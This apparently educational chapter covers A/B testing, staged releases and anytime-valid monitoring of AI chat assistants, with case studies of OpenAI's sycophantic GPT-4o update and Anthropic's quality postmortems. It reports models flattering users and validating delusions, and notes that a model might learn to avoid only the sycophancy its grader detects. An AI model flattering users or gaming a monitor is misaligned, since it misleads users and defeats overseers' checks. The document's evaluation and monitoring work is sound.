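To learn what people do with a new version's replies, the developer has to show those replies to some users. An A/B test gives the new version to one randomly assigned group while another group keeps the old version.

Random assignment balances even traits that nobody has measured. Suppose a tenth of the chat assistant's users often bring false beliefs, and the developer doesn't know who they are. If the developer randomly assigns 500,000 users to each version, the share of such users will almost always be between 9.9 and 10.1 per cent in both groups. The same goes for age, mood and any other trait. Both groups also experience the same news and school holidays. Any remaining difference comes from the version or from chance, and the developer can calculate how much chance is likely to contribute. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment*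 (2015) describes this as isolating the effect of a change "from extraneous sources of variance".

A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection, even when its result looks convincing. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe a series of A/B tests on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They calculated from these tests that their changes had raised the share of users who came back the next day by 13.2 per cent. That share rose by 13.7 per cent across the whole product over the same period. They did not treat the close match as confirmation, because other parts of the app had also changed and they had no comparison group for the whole product.

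### Assigning users rather than conversations

Assigning each user to one version for the whole test prevents one version's mistakes from affecting the other's results through the same user. If the developer instead chose a version at random for each conversation, most users would talk to both. If the new version agrees with a user on Monday that antibiotics cure flu, the user may repeat the claim to the old version on Tuesday. The old version's results then include the effects of the new version's mistake. The problem is worse if the assistant has a memory, because the old version may read what the new version told the user.

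Companies usually assign users to versions with a formula that turns each user's ID into a random-looking number, then group users by that number. The same person gets the same version every time without anyone keeping a list. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes a test of AI search on the social platform RedNote that gave each group 10 per cent of traffic in this way and ran all the versions over the same period. The developer should change the formula for each new test. Otherwise, people who shared a group in the last test will share one again, and may still be affected by the version they had.

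Before looking at any outcome, the developer should compare the sizes of the groups. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a test with 1,328 users in one group and 1,346 in the other, a gap that chance easily explains. If an even split produced groups of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000, the gap would be about seven standard deviations. That would mean something had removed people from one group, such as a fault that crashes the app before it records the user, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The developer can also give both groups the old version for a few days. If the groups' results differ by more than chance allows, the test is faulty.

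Each user should count towards the group she was assigned to, even if she stops using the assistant. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, measures success mainly by how regularly users engage and by the average amount of engagement among those who engage at all. The second measure can rise even if nobody uses the product more. Suppose 500 users of the old version write 20 messages each and another 100 write 2 each, an average of 17. If the new version drives the 100 away, the average rises to 20. That loss would show up in the first measure, so the two need to be read together.

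Users who leave can hide harm in the same way. If vulnerable users leave because the new version upset them in their first conversation, they have no later conversations in which it could harm them, so its rate of harm per conversation may fall. The developer should therefore also report the share of all assigned users who encountered the harm.

### A safety measure as well as a satisfaction measure

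Most A/B tests measure whether people like a product and keep using it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) is unusually clear about the limits of such measures. It presents a method for predicting engagement, defined partly by whether a user returns within six hours, and uses the predictions only to choose which versions to test live, "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure".

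The developer of the chat assistant needs a satisfaction measure, such as the share of users who return the next day, because a safe version helps only if people want to use it. It also needs its chosen safety measures, the rates at which the assistant endorses false claims and disputes true ones. A grader should label a random sample from both groups, and human reviewers should not know which version produced the replies they check.

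Interpreting one measure sometimes requires a second. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* tested an assistant that could pass customers to a human agent. The share of its replies that offered to do so fell from 9.56 to 2.49 per cent, which could have meant that it was solving more problems or that it was refusing help to people who needed it. The rate at which customers actually reached a human barely changed, from 8.56 to 8.20 per cent, so the second explanation looks less likely. The share of customers who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the interval ran from −2 to +12, so the test was too small to show whether customers were better off.

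Zhu and colleagues used a common compromise when testing Ash. They had clinicians review each candidate set of instructions, and rejected any that did worse than the current one on safety or sycophancy tests run outside the live product. From the rest, they chose the one that most increased next-day return. They argue that return is an adequate stand-in for clinical benefit because Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, and because surveys burden users and many drop out. But people may return because they are getting better, in which case getting them to return more often, perhaps by flattering them, would not make them any better. The safety tests might catch flattery, but a candidate could pass them and still cause harm that appears only with live users.

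### How large the groups must be

The smallest difference that matters is *d*, and the average rate in the two groups is *p*. With *n* independent conversations in each group, the measured difference has a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The usual plan accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, so the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives 15.7*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², which people round to

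*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes this as a widely used rule of thumb. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the required sample. To detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, with an average rate of 1.05 per cent and a difference of 0.1 percentage points, a test needs about 166,000 conversations in each group. To detect a rise from 10 to 12 per 100,000, it needs about 4.4 million in each group.

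The 4.4 million conversations in each group would contain about 440 cases of harm under the old version and 528 under the new one, so the test would expose users to about 88 harmful conversations that they would not otherwise have had. Detecting a rise of a fifth in any rare harm takes roughly as many cases, because detection depends more on the number of cases than on the number of conversations.

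In the running example, the old version endorses false beliefs in 0.08 per cent of conversations, and the developer will not tolerate a rise of 0.02 points. The formula gives about 360,000 conversations per group. The new version passes if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below 0.02 points. If it is no worse than the old version, it has about an 85 per cent chance of passing. If it is worse by exactly 0.02 points, the interval will include 0.02 in 95 tests out of 100, making those tests inconclusive. Even if the true rise is 0.04 points, the whole interval will lie above 0.02 only about three times in four. The developer's plan for an inconclusive test may therefore matter as much as the sample size.

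These sample sizes assume a perfect grader. If the grader catches 80 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the others, the flagged rate rises only from 0.264 to 0.280 per cent. Because the difference is smaller and the false flags add noise, the test needs 1.7 million conversations per group instead of 360,000. Having people check the flagged conversations can reverse much of this increase.

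### Repeated conversations and novelty

The formula also assumes that conversations are independent. If each user has *m* conversations and the correlation between two conversations by the same user is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The table shows the effect.

| Change to detect | Independent conversations per group | With 20 per user and a correlation of 0.1 |
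|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent to 2 per cent | 2,400 | 6,900 |
| 1.0 per cent to 1.1 per cent | 166,000 | 482,000 |
| 0.08 per cent to 0.10 per cent | 360,000 | 1.04 million |
| 10 to 12 per 100,000 | 4.4 million | 12.8 million |

Twenty such conversations contain as much information as about seven independent ones. With this correlation, even a thousand conversations with one user would contain less information than ten independent ones. Adding users is therefore a much better way to enlarge a test than collecting more conversations from the same users.

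Real users don't all have 20 conversations, and heavy users add more to the uncertainty than the simple factor accounts for. Zhou and colleagues at Apple avoid this problem by treating the rate as one average per user divided by another, such as bad conversations per user over conversations per user. They estimate how much both counts vary between users from past data covering the same length of time as the planned test. In a small example about sessions that end in a purchase or similar action, the ordinary formula gave a sample size of 1,440 sessions per group, and theirs gave 3,986. On real data, an experiment planned for one week needed four.

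Even a test with enough conversations can end too early. In the first days, users may try to trick the new version or tell it absurd things to see what it does. This novelty effect fades. In a primacy effect, users keep their old habits for a while, so the full effect of the change appears only later. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) proposes a way to estimate long-term effects when both are present. Suppose the new version endorses false beliefs more often than the old one, by 0.04 points in the first week and 0.01 after that. The difference would be above the limit in a one-week test and, at an average of 0.025, in a two-week test, although the lasting difference is below it.

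The developer should therefore run the test for whole weeks and plot the difference between the two versions by the number of days since each user first got the new one. If the difference is still changing when the test ends, its average describes neither the first days nor what will happen later. Each of the Ash tests ran for about 48 hours, which was too short to show whether users' interest would last.

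If the assistant's developer gives each version to 5 per cent of users, each group has about 500,000 conversations a day. After adjusting for the imperfect grader and repeated use, the test needs 4.9 million conversations per group, or about ten days, so two full weeks would be enough. In two weeks, a new version that is worse by 0.02 percentage points would cause about 1,400 extra harmful conversations.

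### How an A/B test approved the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed an A/B test before the company released it to everyone. It was one of a series of updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each made by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them. This one included changes involving memory, fresher data and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but testing them separately couldn't show their combined effect.

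The feedback change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI measured their ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These results looked good. Staff who knew the model well also talked to it, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. Several thought the model felt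 slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of an impression nobody could quantify. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The New York Times published a more critical account in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the investigation, a version called "HH" inside OpenAI became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of ChatGPT's success. The model behaviour team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers gave priority to engagement and approved it.

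In both accounts, good figures from users outweighed the doubts of people who had talked to the model, but the accounts differ on how specific those doubts were. OpenAI described a vague feeling, while according to the newspaper, a team identified the problem that later forced the rollback. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and The Decoder's version is second-hand, so neither is conclusive. If the newspaper is right, better measurement alone would not have prevented the release.

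The release began on Thursday 24 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that accompany every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started the rollback. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that the rollback had reached all users by late Tuesday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

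Rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to The Decoder, the restored version from March was sycophantic too. An A/B test can miss a slow decline like this because it compares the new version only with the one before. If five updates in a row each raise the rate of endorsed false beliefs by 0.015 percentage points, each is within the 0.02-point limit, but together they nearly double the rate, from 0.08 to 0.155 per cent. A developer can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed limit or a much older version.

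### Approval as evidence about flattery

OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence that the update was good for them, although sycophancy is a harm that users tend to approve of. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) showed this in experiments where people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. One possible reason is that the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The sycophantic model would have won an A/B test that measured ratings and whether users returned.

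User approval was weak evidence about whether the update was sycophantic, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an update is sycophantic. If it is, there is a 90 per cent chance that users will prefer it to the old version, and if it isn't, an 80 per cent chance. When the test shows that users do prefer it, the chance that it is sycophantic rises only to 22 per cent. Now suppose expert testers sense that something is off with 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of others. If they sense it with this update, the chance rises from 22 to 46 per cent. An expert's vague unease can therefore deserve more weight as evidence of sycophancy than a precise measurement of what users prefer.

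OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to measure sycophancy in enough detail, and a larger test would not have helped. If an update doubled the rate of sycophantic conversations from 1 to 2 per cent, a developer that measured sycophancy would need only about 6,900 conversations per group to detect the change, even after allowing for repeated use by the same users.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

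After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, reliability and honesty, could now block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with flattery only if users eventually tired of it.

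The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training its next major model. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also graded a random sample of live replies for sycophancy, a measure that the April test lacked. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users. However, OpenAI called the live figures preliminary and gave no underlying rates, sample sizes or intervals with them. If the grader resembled the one used in training, the model may also have learned to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects.

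The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes how OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers after an outcry. The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI officially cited declining use, but according to the Wall Street Journal, officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm hard to contain.

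In December 2025, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The instruction shows that the pressure behind the April decision remained. Futurism took it as a return to chasing engagement, but the phrase alone doesn't show that, since a company could also use signals from users to find harm.

Outside evidence from 2026 suggests that the models have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* mentions research involving the City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But in the live data that Williams and colleagues published, encouragement of emotional reliance more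 than doubled when GPT-5.4 replaced its predecessor.

OpenAI could have made its models less sycophantic without keeping its promise about release decisions. Public evidence that it had held back an update because testers distrusted it, even though users liked it, would be much stronger than any of these scores.

### Other ways a comparison misleads

Developers often measure dozens of things in one test. If two versions are identical and the developer checks 20 independent measures, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show a difference. People who want or oppose the release can then pick out whichever chance result supports their position. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of measures. With 20 measures, this nearly doubles the sample needed, and a developer that doesn't enlarge the sample will miss more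 real harm.

When a version has to pass every safety measure, adding measures makes it harder for a bad version to pass, but also for a good one. If a harmless version has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent measures, it has only an 11 per cent chance of passing them all. Roughly doubling the sample would raise the chance of passing all ten to 80 per cent. The developer can also name one or two measures on which the release will depend, and treat unexpected results in the others as hypotheses to test on new users.

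Choosing the best of several versions creates another error, the winner's curse, because the best result is usually partly luck and so overstates the true gain. At Ash, Zhu and colleagues ran eight rounds of tests with up to three candidates in each. Only two of the winning results were statistically significant on their own, and in one round no candidate beat the current instructions. The winners' measured gains added up to a 29.4 per cent rise in next-day return, which fell to 13.2 per cent after Zhu and colleagues corrected for having picked the largest gains. Likewise, a developer that picks the version with the lowest measured rate of harm will tend to underestimate its true rate. Testing the winner again on different users gives a less biased estimate.

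An average can also improve while outcomes for a small group get worse. Suppose 1 per cent of users are prone to delusions, and the assistant endorses a false belief in 1 per cent of their conversations and 0.07 per cent of everyone else's. The new version raises the rate to 3 per cent for the users prone to delusions and lowers it to 0.04 per cent for everyone else. If all users talk to the assistant equally often, the overall rate falls from 0.079 to 0.070 per cent, so the new version passes a test based on that rate even though it triples the rate for the users most at risk.

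Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per cent within the group takes only about 800 of its conversations under each version, or 2,300 after correcting for repeated use. If the group makes up 1 per cent of traffic, the test needs about 230,000 conversations per version in total. The developer has to define the group before the test, using information that predates it, because the new version could affect what users write during the test and so change who belongs to the group.

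Some groups are too small to change an average much. When OpenAI was about to retire GPT-4o, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still talked to it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. If all of them had left, the number of daily users would have fallen by 0.1 per cent. Small groups can also be overlooked before a live test. The engagement predictions in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* are not broken down by language, country or type of user. A version that helps a minority but barely changes the average might never get a live test, and none of the reported measures would show what that minority had lost.

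Finally, an A/B test assumes that what one group receives does not affect the other. Rumours can spread between users, and the product itself can also connect the groups. ChatGPT with GPT-5 uses a router to choose which model answers each message, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models and which replies they prefer. If people in the new group reward flattering replies, the router could learn to send more messages to the more flattering model for both groups, though OpenAI has not reported this happening. The developer can prevent this by freezing such components during the test and keeping the test's data out of training.

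When people influence each other directly, the developer can assign whole schools, companies or cities to one version. This makes the estimate much less precise. In companies with 1,000 conversations each, a correlation of 0.01 between colleagues' conversations multiplies the sample needed for the same precision by about 11. The developer can also give the new version to 10 per cent of users in some cities and 50 per cent in others, choosing the cities at random. If people who kept the old version do worse in the cities where more of their neighbours have the new one, the harm is spreading, and the simple difference between users of the two versions underestimates it.

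## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

A fixed-length A/B test produces its result at the end, and until then half the people in it may be using a worse version. A developer can limit the damage by starting with very few users and adding more only when the results so far are acceptable. Each stage is a separate test and needs a measure, a threshold that stops the release, and a named person who decides whether to continue.

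The developer of the chat assistant might use this plan:

| Stage | Conversations in a week | Who decides | Measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 70,000 | Head of model behaviour | Faults that staff report, and a random sample that reviewers read | Any serious fault that nobody can explain |
| Volunteers | 350,000 | Head of safety testing | Share of conversations in which the assistant endorses a false belief | Strong evidence that the share is above 0.1 per cent |
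| 1 per cent of users, chosen at random | 700,000 | Safety engineer on duty | The same share, compared with a control group | Strong evidence that it is higher than in the control group |
| 10 per cent of users | 7 million | Head of safety testing | The same comparison within each main language and topic | An interval for the rise that lies wholly above 0.02 points |
| Everyone except a small control group | About 70 million | Head of safety testing | All of these, with complaints and outside reports | Any of these thresholds |

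The real plan should name people, including deputies for nights and weekends. None of them should have a bonus that depends on the launch.

### What each stage can detect

Staff find faults that anyone would notice, such as crashes or a strange tone, and they can explain exactly what went wrong. But they know how the assistant works and mostly use it for their jobs, so few of them will express a false belief about medicine to it. Volunteers ask about more things, but they tend to be enthusiasts, and the developer has no comparable group using the old version. A low rate of harm among volunteers is weak evidence about everyone else.

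The 1 per cent stage is the first with random assignment, so it is the first that can show whether the new version caused a difference. With a perfect grader, detecting a doubling of endorsed false beliefs from 0.08 to 0.16 per cent would take about 30,000 conversations per group, which this stage collects in less than a day. Detecting the rise of 0.02 percentage points would take 4.9 million per group after allowing for grader errors and repeated use. Collecting those would take seven weeks at this stage, so one week without a detected increase doesn't rule out a rise that small.

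At the 10 per cent stage, the developer can compare languages and topics separately. A week with no cases of a given harm would also rule out rates above about 1 in 2.3 million, if the grader caught every case. Some faults appear only after full release, because they come from heavy load, users who influence one another or attackers who now find the system worth studying.

Every stage can also miss some kinds of failure. Statisticians call the total probability of these unseen kinds the "missing mass". I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If five kinds of failure have each appeared once in 100,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation contains an unseen kind is about 5 in 100,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper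 bound on this probability that holds no matter when the developer stops testing. But a bound from the staff stage doesn't apply to the public, because the public will ask for different things.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A developer that wants to stop a harmful release early will check the results every day or every hour, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one look, at a sample size fixed in advance. If a team tests two identical versions at the 5 per cent level and looks ten times at even intervals, it has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The measured difference fluctuates by chance, and a team that stops the first time it crosses the significance threshold never sees it fall back. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks continuously is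 certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Netflix runs canary tests, in which a small random group of users gets new software before everyone else. Its developers kept repeating statistical tests that were valid only once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested after every new pair of observations. Two ordinary tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and their sequential test, which allows for constant checking, raised none. On real releases, the sequential test detected a playback failure in 11 seconds and slower starts in about 65, while Netflix's earlier method would have taken half an hour or more. An AI developer can't expect such speed, because someone has to judge whether a reply was harmful, whereas software logs a failed video automatically.

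The same mistake occurs in monitoring AI products. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common method for checking whether an AI grader still agrees with human labels, in which an ordinary test is repeated on the latest results. The method raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

### A score that can be checked at any time

Suppose the developer wants to test the claim that at most 0.1 per cent of conversations are harmful, and worries that the rate might be 0.3 per cent. It starts a running score at 1 and updates it after each conversation:

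- after a harmful conversation, it multiplies the score by 3
- after a harmless one, it multiplies the score by 0.998

It stops the release if the score ever reaches 20.

The multipliers compare how well the two rates predict each result. A harmful conversation is three times as likely at 0.3 per cent as at 0.1 per cent (0.003/0.001), and a harmless one is slightly less likely (0.997/0.999, or about 0.998). A program should use the unrounded figure. After *n* conversations, of which *k* were harmful, the score is

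3ᵏ × 0.998ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 4 harmful conversations in the first 1,000, the score is about 11, and the release continues. A fifth harmful conversation would have raised the score to about 33 and stopped the release.

To see why the team can look as often as it likes, think of the score as a gambler's money. If the true rate is exactly 0.1 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × 0.998 ≈ 1

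so the gambler is playing a fair game, and on average still has the £1 she started with. If more than 1 gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped there, the average would be more than £1, which a fair game doesn't allow. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks. At a lower true rate, the game is worse than fair and the chance is smaller still. This result is known as Ville's inequality. For a false-alarm risk of α, the threshold is 1/α.

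Logarithms show how long detection takes. Each harmful conversation adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the logarithm of the score, and each harmless one subtracts about 0.002. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent, the average gain per conversation is

0.003 × 1.0986 − 0.997 × 0.0020 ≈ 0.0013

The logarithm of the score has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes roughly 3.0/0.0013 ≈ 2,300 conversations, about 7 of them harmful. The true average is nearer 2,600, because the last jump usually carries the score past 20. Tests vary a lot, and roughly one in ten would take more than 5,000 conversations. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the average is about 400.

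The score is worse at detecting rates just above the limit. One harmful conversation raises it about as much as 550 harmless ones lower it, so it tends to rise only when the rate is above about 0.18 per cent. If the rate is 0.15 per cent, the claim is false but the alarm may never sound. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by re-estimating the likely failure rate from earlier results and adjusting the next multiplier to match. The developer can also run several scores, aimed at 0.15, 0.3 and 1 per cent, and stop when their average reaches 20. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that averaging such scores needs no correction for multiple tests.

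A long good record can also delay an alarm. After 10,000 conversations at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the score will typically have fallen to about 1/8,000. If a change to the assistant then raises the rate to 0.3 per cent, detection takes about 9,300 more conversations, compared with 2,300 if the score had not fallen. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats monitoring after release as a search for the moment when behaviour changed. One method, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to divide the gambler's £1 among many gamblers who start at different times, so that some still have money when the change comes.

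### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on correct labels. Suppose the developer uses the grader from the earlier examples, which catches 80 per cent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of harmless ones. If the developer counts every flag as a harmful conversation, the score will rise even if the assistant never endorses a false belief, and will reach 20 after about 15,000 conversations. To avoid this, the developer can have people confirm each flag, or base the score on the expected flag rates, which are 0.28 per cent of conversations at the limit and 0.44 per cent at the feared rate. With the second method, each flag multiplies the score by only 1.57, and detection takes about 7,700 conversations.

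The guarantee also holds only if the chance of harm in the next conversation is at most 0.1 per cent, whatever happened in earlier conversations. One user who repeats the same false belief in three conversations can break this condition and multiply the score by 27, so the developer should count only one conversation per user.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, show how badly a monitor can fail when its assumptions are wrong. They attached one to programs that forecast quantities such as electricity use and road traffic. On artificial data that met the assumptions, the monitor raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On real data with no added faults, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would have allowed about 7. Each alarm also triggered an adjustment to the program, and at the worst moment in one run, these adjustments made the squared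 error about 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. An AI developer can check for such problems by first running its monitor, with the automatic response connected, on two groups of users who both have the old version.

News and rumours can raise the rate of harm even when the new version is not at fault. The developer can avoid this problem by using two random groups of equal size and looking only at which group each harmful conversation comes from. The developer multiplies the score by 4/3 when the conversation comes from the new version's group and by 2/3 when it comes from the old one's. If the versions are equally safe, either group is equally likely, so this is again a fair game. If the new version doubles the rate, the score reaches 20 after about 53 harmful conversations in total. A rumour that doubles the rate in both groups makes harmful conversations arrive faster but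 doesn't change how they are split between the groups. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops this kind of comparison for counts of software errors.

An alarm may also mean that the grader has changed. To detect this, Li has the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled examples, and keeps a separate running score of its disagreements with the labels. Nothing that happens to the product can affect those examples. When Li replaced the grader with a different model, this method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When he gave the grader stricter instructions, which also set off the product's alarm, the method correctly identified the grader in 110 of 120 runs. The method works partly by waiting for a set number of further interactions before attributing an alarm to the product. For a dangerous fault, the developer should roll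 back first and use the waiting time to find the cause.

Li also found that a single score for all topics never detected a mild fault confined to one topic, while a separate score for each topic did. With ten scores, each needs a threshold of 200 instead of 20 to keep the same overall risk of a false alarm. In the worked example, this raises the number of conversations needed from 2,300 to about 4,100 in the affected topic.

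### Setting the stopping rule

The threshold of 20 comes from the habit of accepting a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A false alarm delays a good version, but a missed harm hurts people, so 5 per cent may be too strict. Suppose the new version has 100,000 conversations a day at the 1 per cent stage, and reviewers can label 500 of them. If the true rate is 0.3 per cent, the formula gives these results:

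| Score that stops the release | Highest risk of a false alarm | Labelled conversations before the alarm | Harmful conversations users have had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1,240 | 740 |
| 20 | 5% | 2,300 | 1,380 |
| 100 | 1% | 3,550 | 2,130 |

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the version is this bad. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 then prevents 64 harmful conversations on average (a tenth of 640) and raises the chance of a false alarm by up to 13.5 percentage points. The lower threshold is worth it if the developer would rather have one false alarm than about 470 harmful conversations. Doubling the number of reviewers would halve the harm at every threshold without adding false alarms.

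Very severe harms need a different rule. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) recommends counting rare but severe events separately, under a zero-tolerance rule, because a rate can hide them. If the assistant were flagged even once for advising a user to stop a needed medicine, that could freeze the release at its current size, and a confirmed case could trigger a rollback. This only works if the monitor misses few real cases. The monitors that Schirmer and colleagues studied can be set to limit missed cases instead of false alarms. For situations where a single violation would do serious harm, the researchers suggest a stricter way of setting the threshold, which needs more labelled examples.

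The plan also needs a rule for moving on, because a good version may never set off the alarm and the test could run forever. Lindon and colleagues let a test end once it has shown, with a stated confidence, that any difference is too small to matter. The assistant's developer could keep a second score that divides by 3 for each harmful conversation and multiplies by about 1.002 for each harmless one. When this score reaches 20, the developer has good evidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below 0.3 per cent. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, that takes about 3,300 conversations. With no harmful conversations at all, it takes about 1,500, compared with 1,000 by the rule of three. The extra 500 are needed so that the developer can check the results at any time.

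If the grader breaks or nobody can reach the person who decides whether to expand the release, it should stay at its current size. Otherwise, a monitoring failure would be treated like a week without harm.

### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that got past small canary groups, spot checks and safety evaluations. All three were in the systems that run Claude rather than in the models' training. From 5 August, one fault sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.

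Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to see in an average. Suppose an assistant completes 90 per cent of tasks, but a fault lowers this to 50 per cent on 0.8 per cent of requests. The overall rate falls by only 0.32 points, and a comparison would need about 143,000 tasks in each group to detect the drop.

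Some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests, because after one request went to the wrong server, their next requests were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misdirected message. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. A developer can make this connection easier by recording the version, server type and settings behind each complaint, and by measuring faults per user as well as per request.

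Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints to three changes to the programming tool. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It told users about this, but many disliked the result, and it reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool kept deleting it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, Anthropic told Claude to keep its messages short, which made it worse at programming.

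The memory bug passed human and automated code reviews, use by Anthropic's own staff, and several kinds of software tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The instruction to write less had also passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

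Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude, and to give changes that might make it less capable longer trial periods and gradual releases. This suggests that it had not been releasing all such changes gradually, although it already used canary groups in 2025. By the time it made these promises, it had lost some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and complaints from users who felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Both episodes concerned quality, but a safety fault that appeared only in resumed sessions or on one type of server would be just as easy to miss.

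### Rehearsing the rollback

An early alarm helps little if the developer can't act on it quickly. Anthropic began releasing its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September 2025, but didn't finish until 16 September on its own platform and 18 September on Amazon's. It fixed another fault by rolling back in stages, starting with Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, added Claude Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. For the chat assistant, a rise of 0.02 points means 2,000 extra harmful conversations a day after full release, so a rollback that takes 12 days instead of one would allow 22,000 more.

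The old version may no longer work as it did, because other parts of the system have changed. Dependencies between parts can go unnoticed, as Anthropic found. In December 2024, it added a workaround for a fault in how Claude chose its next word. In August 2025, it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper fault.

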